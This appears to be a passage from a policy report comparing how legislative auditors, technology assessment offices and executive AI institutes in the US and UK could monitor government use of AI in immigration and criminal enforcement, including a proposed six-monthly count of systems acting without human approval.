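A government can also agree to a recommendation and mark it as closed without anyone carrying it out. The committee had asked for senior officials' appointment letters to include digital responsibilities, such as fixing risky old systems. Mian marked this as closed in late 2025 but left it to departments, and the government's digital service does not check whether they comply. In June 2026 the committee challenged the government's closure of several other recommendations, on technology suppliers, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Permanent Secretary at the Cabinet Office* (2026). A ministry could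 likewise agree to record who approves each benefit decision, leave the details to local managers and report the matter closed. The NAO would then have to check the records to find out whether managers had done it.

### Private advice from an executive institute

An executive institute can warn ministers much earlier than an auditor, whose report often arrives after they have publicly committed themselves. If the AI Security Institute tested a model for the tax service and found that it could be tricked into revealing taxpayers' records, the institute could tell ministers before the launch. They might be more willing to delay a project if nobody outside the government knew about the problem.

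There appears to be no public example of either CAISI or the AI Security Institute persuading its own government to stop or limit its use of an AI system. The nearest case may be CAISI's critical evaluation, in autumn 2025, of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But NASA and the US Navy had already told staff not to use DeepSeek in January 2025, so the evaluation cannot have caused those bans. It also concerned a foreign competitor's product, which an American administration had little reason to defend.

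Britain's science department closed some internal AI pilots in 2026 and redirected work on ethics guidance, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026). The minister said the closures were meant to speed up the replacement of old systems. Nothing in that explanation suggests that a warning from the institute prompted them.

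The lack of examples is only weak evidence that private advice fails, since a successful warning might never become public. But it means legislators have to take the value of that advice on trust. A government could let them check by publishing the institute's warnings about government systems after a year, together with the ministers' replies.

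## One monitoring task given to five bodies

Suppose a legislature wants a report every six months on how many AI systems in immigration and criminal enforcement act without a human approving each decision, and on how that number has changed. No auditor has published such a figure. Agencies may already have systems that such a report would cover. Human Rights Watch's *Technology Expands ICE's Capacity for Abuse* (2026) reports that witnesses at an unofficial hearing in Congress in July 2026 said DHS is building a growing network of connected systems that collect and process data.

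### What to count

The monitor would first need to define which systems count. It could include any system that, during the six months, took at least one action affecting a person before a named official approved it. Adding someone to an arrest list would be an action, but summarising a file for an officer would not.

Connected systems make counting harder. If one program finds an address, another ranks the person for arrest and a third assigns officers, an agency could list three systems or one. An agency that merged them would report a lower count, although nothing had changed for the people being ranked. The monitor should therefore also publish the number of unapproved actions, and recalculate its previous figure when an agency regroups its systems.

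DHS's public inventory provides a starting list of 97 uses that, as of January 2026, the department had either labelled high-impact or exempted from that label. Someone would have to check them all, drop those unrelated to enforcement, and add the Justice Department's systems and any that DHS left out.

### How the five bodies compare

The times below are estimates based on how long similar work took, and the column on blocking is a judgement. The two British bodies would do the British version of the task.

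| Body | Who can start it | Records it could demand | Time to a first figure | Who could block or bury it | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Either House, a committee with jurisdiction or the Comptroller General (law); ranking members (GAO policy) | Agency records, with a right to sue for most of them (law) | 12 to 18 months after a request, or 6 to 9 under a legal mandate (estimate) | Agencies that withhold logs, or a Comptroller General who won't start | A full report without sensitive material |
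| Revived OTA | A committee chair, the board, or the director after consulting the board (law) | Information from agencies, and documents if the board votes for a subpoena (law) | 18 months to two years, including time to set up the office (estimate) | The board, or a Congress that stops the funding | What the board does not withhold (law) |
| NAO | The Comptroller and Auditor General (law) | Documents and explanations from the departments it examines (law) | 6 to 9 months for a survey, or about a year for a checked figure (estimate) | A department that delays records or disputes the draft | A full report without sensitive material |
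| POST | Its board (practice) | None | 3 to 6 months for a partial count (estimate) | Public bodies that disclose little | A short briefing |
| Executive AI institute | The president or a minister | No general right (law), but whatever the president or minister orders agencies to provide | 2 to 4 months after such an order (estimate) | The same president or minister | Whatever the government decides to publish |

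#### GAO

GAO's procedures explain most of its delay. Under its protocols, GAO normally accepts or declines a request within ten business days. Work then starts when staff are available. GAO's *The Report Process* puts the design of an audit at about three months. After the audit, the agency gets up to 30 days to comment on a draft, GAO issues the report about two weeks later, and the member who requested it can delay publication for another 30 days. These steps can take about six months, not counting the time auditors need to examine logs.

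Later reports would be quicker because GAO could reuse the design. Comments and publication would take about six weeks of each half-year, leaving more than four months to collect and check the data.

Agencies can lengthen this timetable. In a review of its own reports, GAO found that the Pentagon took 34 days on average to comment on drafts and 31 days to complete security reviews, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Calls Out DoD for Slow Pace on Report Comments*. One set of comments took 71 days. GAO issued another report without the Pentagon's comments after the department missed several extended deadlines. An immigration agency could cause similar delays by insisting on a long review for sensitive material.

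GAO might also decline the request. Under its protocols, it considers whether an inspector general is already investigating and whether the matter is before a court. DHS's inspector general is reviewing how the department handles biometric data in immigration enforcement and cannot say when the review will finish, according to Biometric Update's *Lawmakers challenge ICE surveillance expansion as questions mount over DHS oversight*. Bloomberg Government's *Democrats Urge Watchdog Probe of DOJ Immigration Enforcement* notes that GAO reviews programmes for both parties but does not take up every request.

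Either party might want the figure. In January 2025, Republican leaders of the House Homeland Security Committee asked GAO to review the AI and biometrics used in airport screening, partly to protect civil liberties (Nextgov, *Lawmakers call for a review of TSA’s biometric and AI use*, 2025). That December, three of the committee's senior Democrats asked GAO to investigate ICE's rapid hiring (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Thompson, Correa, Thanedar Request GAO Investigation into ICE Hiring Practices*, 2025).

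A member who needs an answer quickly could ask GAO for technical assistance instead. Stanton (2026), a Democratic congressman from Arizona, did this when he asked GAO to compile the data already available on how many emergency management staff the government had sent to support ICE. For AI, such a request might produce a provisional count within weeks, but it would mostly repeat what agencies had reported about themselves.

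#### A revived OTA

Congress would have to rebuild OTA before the office could count anything. Zach Graves, who argued for its revival in 2018, thinks an equivalent office would now need close to $100 million, according to Transformer. That is more than twice the old office's yearly cost, adjusted for inflation.

OTA could send agencies a questionnaire every six months, but the 1972 Act does not require it to publish the results. As passed, the Act lets OTA's board withhold findings on any ground in the Freedom of Information Act, including protection of law enforcement records. In a study of enforcement systems, the board could use that ground to withhold nearly everything except the total. Representative Takano's bill would require publication.

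R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* also considers recreating OTA's function inside GAO and reports lingering doubts among conservatives about the old office's effectiveness and "political baggage". Placing the function there would suit this task because auditors could check the count.

#### The British offices

The NAO could examine the Home Office, which runs immigration enforcement, but it does not audit local police forces, which do most criminal enforcement. It could invite the forces to answer a survey but has no general right to their logs. The British figure would therefore be much more reliable for immigration than for policing.

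POST could publish sooner because it would only collect what public bodies had already disclosed. Its count would be a minimum. If the count rose from eight systems to 15, readers could not tell whether police had bought more software or disclosed more of what they already had.

#### An executive institute

CAISI could probably be the fastest of the five if it had an order as strong as the one that created DOGE. Its staff is small, but counting systems takes less work than testing them.

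The president would see the figure first. He could publish it when it fell and withhold it when it rose, so the published figures would tend to make his record look better than it was. Even a missing report would be hard to interpret, because he could say that CAISI had been busy with other work.

### If an intelligence agency owns the systems

For ordinary enforcement agencies, the five bodies are ranked below by how likely each is to publish a figure that someone outside the agency has checked. The public would probably see nothing about an intelligence agency, so there the ranking is based on which body could get a figure at all.

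| Body | Ordinary enforcement | Intelligence agency | Executive refuses all cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| NAO | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Revived OTA | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Executive AI institute | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| POST | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The executive institute moves from fourth to first if the president orders the intelligence agency to open its records, but he and his staff might be the only people who read the institute's findings.

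GAO would need support from one of the intelligence committees, and even then the CIA might withhold the records. In 2019 Gene Dodaro, then Comptroller General, told a House subcommittee that GAO had more trouble when the request came from a different committee, according to McClanahan. The NAO could look for AI contracts in the British agencies' accounts, but those would not show whether officers approve the software's decisions. A revived OTA could ask intelligence agencies, although the original office left them out of its surveillance survey.

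America's inspector general for the intelligence agencies and Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner would probably do this task better than any of the five bodies, because both can examine how officers use a system.

### If the executive refuses all cooperation

Refusal is a realistic possibility. FedScoop reported that at Eric Ueland's hearing in November 2026, Senator Gary Peters accused OMB of refusing to cooperate with GAO audits.

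If the government refused to cooperate, an executive institute would be useless, because it takes its orders from that government. POST would lose very little, since it relies on public information. OTA could try to issue a subpoena, but it would need a vote from a member of the president's party.

GAO and the NAO could still publish a range. Suppose auditors use contracts, court filings and public inventories to investigate DHS's 97 entries. They establish that 12 systems act without approval and 50 do not, but they cannot find out about the other 35. The true figure is between 12 and 47. If DHS disclosed less the next time and the number of unknown systems rose to 60, the range would become too wide to show a trend, but readers would at least know that DHS's secrecy was responsible.

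GAO ranks slightly ahead of the NAO in this case because it can also go to court. The gap is small because a lawsuit could take years, and a British department would have to defend its refusal before a committee with an opposition chair.

### Borrowing testers for an auditor

Combining bodies or changing the law could repair some of these weaknesses. GAO could borrow testers from CAISI to check whether software waits for an officer's approval before acting. This would be quicker than recruiting testers, since GAO's Office of Inspector General found that hiring took GAO an average of at least 103 days in fiscal year 2024.

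Congress has used borrowed staff for oversight before. The CARES Act, the main pandemic relief law of March 2020, created a five-member commission to monitor emergency lending by the Treasury and the Federal Reserve. Party leaders in both chambers chose its members. According to *Congressional Oversight Provisions in the Coronavirus Aid, Relief, and Economic Security* (Wilhelm, 2022), the commission could hire experts, hold hearings and ask agencies to lend it staff, and it had to report every 30 days. The 1972 Act also lets agencies lend people to OTA.

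Apparently no one has published a proposal for CAISI to lend testers to GAO in particular. The arrangement would depend on the executive's goodwill, because the Commerce Department could refuse to release anyone. GAO should therefore have a contract with a university as a backup, although that would cost more.

### A standing legal mandate

A law requiring the count every six months would fix more of GAO's weaknesses. GAO gives work mandated by Congress priority over members' requests, and it publishes mandated reports immediately, so no member could delay them for 30 days.

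The CARES Act is a precedent here too. It required GAO to report every two months on the government's response to the pandemic. GAO (2020) produced the first report in June, about three months after the law passed. Naylor (2020) reported that the Act gave GAO $20 million for hiring, and that GAO had done similar work on the bank rescue and economic stimulus after the 2008 financial crisis. An AI count would probably take longer to start, because auditors would have to find and compare logs at agencies that may not keep them. The law requiring the count should therefore also require agencies to record each approval.

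The cost would be modest. GAO's budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes about $743 million for the equivalent of 3,190 full-time staff, or roughly $233,000 each. If the count needed 20 people, their pay and benefits would come to about $4.7 million a year. But under that request GAO would already have fewer staff than in 2025, when it had 3,540 on the same measure. Unless Congress paid for the extra work, GAO would have to take those 20 people from other audits, and members of Congress would wait longer for the reports they had requested.

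A fixed definition would also be easier to game. An agency could add an "approve" button that officers press hundreds of times an hour, and its count of unapproved actions would fall to zero. The law could discourage this by requiring GAO to publish how long officers spend on each of the software's decisions and how often they reject them.

Separation of powers is less of a problem, because GAO would only inspect and report, which *Bowsher v. Synar* allows. A president might still claim executive privilege over his instructions to an agency.

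### An equal right for the minority party

Congress could write into law GAO's policy of treating chairs and ranking members equally. It could follow the model of a 1928 law that lets any seven members of the House oversight committee, or any five of its Senate counterpart, request information from an executive agency, which must supply it. The minority party usually has enough members to use this rule. Congress could let the same number of members require a GAO audit.

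Enforcing the 1928 law has been difficult. House Democrats used it to seek records about the government's lease of a Washington building to Trump's hotel business. A federal appeals court allowed their lawsuit to proceed in 2020. They dropped the case in 2023 after the Supreme Court agreed to hear it, and the Court vacated the appeals court's ruling. A minority that could start an audit might therefore be unable to get a judge to order the records released.

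The Congressional Research Service cites a scholar's argument that an office serving Congress must be useful to the minority as well as the majority, and that both parties should oversee it closely so that they share the credit or blame. Even under a strict limit on minority requests, one request would be enough to sustain the six-monthly count if the law said that the audit continued until both parties agreed to stop it.

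### A cleared team for the intelligence committees

Members of Congress have tried for decades to confirm GAO's right to audit intelligence agencies. Leon Panetta, then a Democratic congressman and later director of the CIA, introduced the CIA Accountability Act to do this in 1987, but it did not pass. McClanahan argues that his proposal to confirm that right would cost nothing extra, because GAO would not have to take on more duties. That is true of the legal change alone, but a report every six months would be a new duty and need money.

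The CIA sends restricted material to the intelligence committees but not to GAO. A smaller change that might get around this is to lend cleared GAO auditors to the intelligence committee, which GAO can do for up to a year at a time. As committee staff, they could probably read the material, count the systems and check the CIA's answers for gaps.

This would give the committee a better figure without a new law. But the committee's leaders would control the work and could end it if the result embarrassed their president. The CIA might object that more readers would increase the risk of leaks. It could also argue, as the Justice Department did in 1988, that some of the work falls under the president's constitutional powers. Voters would learn nothing unless the committee persuaded the executive to release a total.

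### Faster court enforcement

A right to records is of little use to a monitor that reports every six months if courts take years to enforce it. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019. He did not testify until June 2021, after a court fight and a settlement. A monitor that waited that long for agency logs would miss four reports in a row.

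Members of both parties have proposed faster procedures for congressional subpoenas. A bill by Darrell Issa, a Republican, passed the House in 2017, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, included similar rules in a broader bill that passed the House in 2021. Neither bill became law. Congress could do the same for GAO by requiring judges to hear its lawsuits for records quickly and by shortening the 20-day waiting periods in section 716.

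A faster court process would not settle whether GAO can sue at all. Brookings' *GAO's role in appropriations oversight* points out that courts decide few disputes about federal spending law, partly because such cases are hard to get before a judge. Judges could still dismiss GAO's case for lack of standing, as one did in *Walker v. Cheney*. GAO might be wise to limit its first case under the new rules to a narrow request for one agency's approval logs. If the Supreme Court ruled against GAO, every agency would know that it could refuse GAO's requests without being sued.
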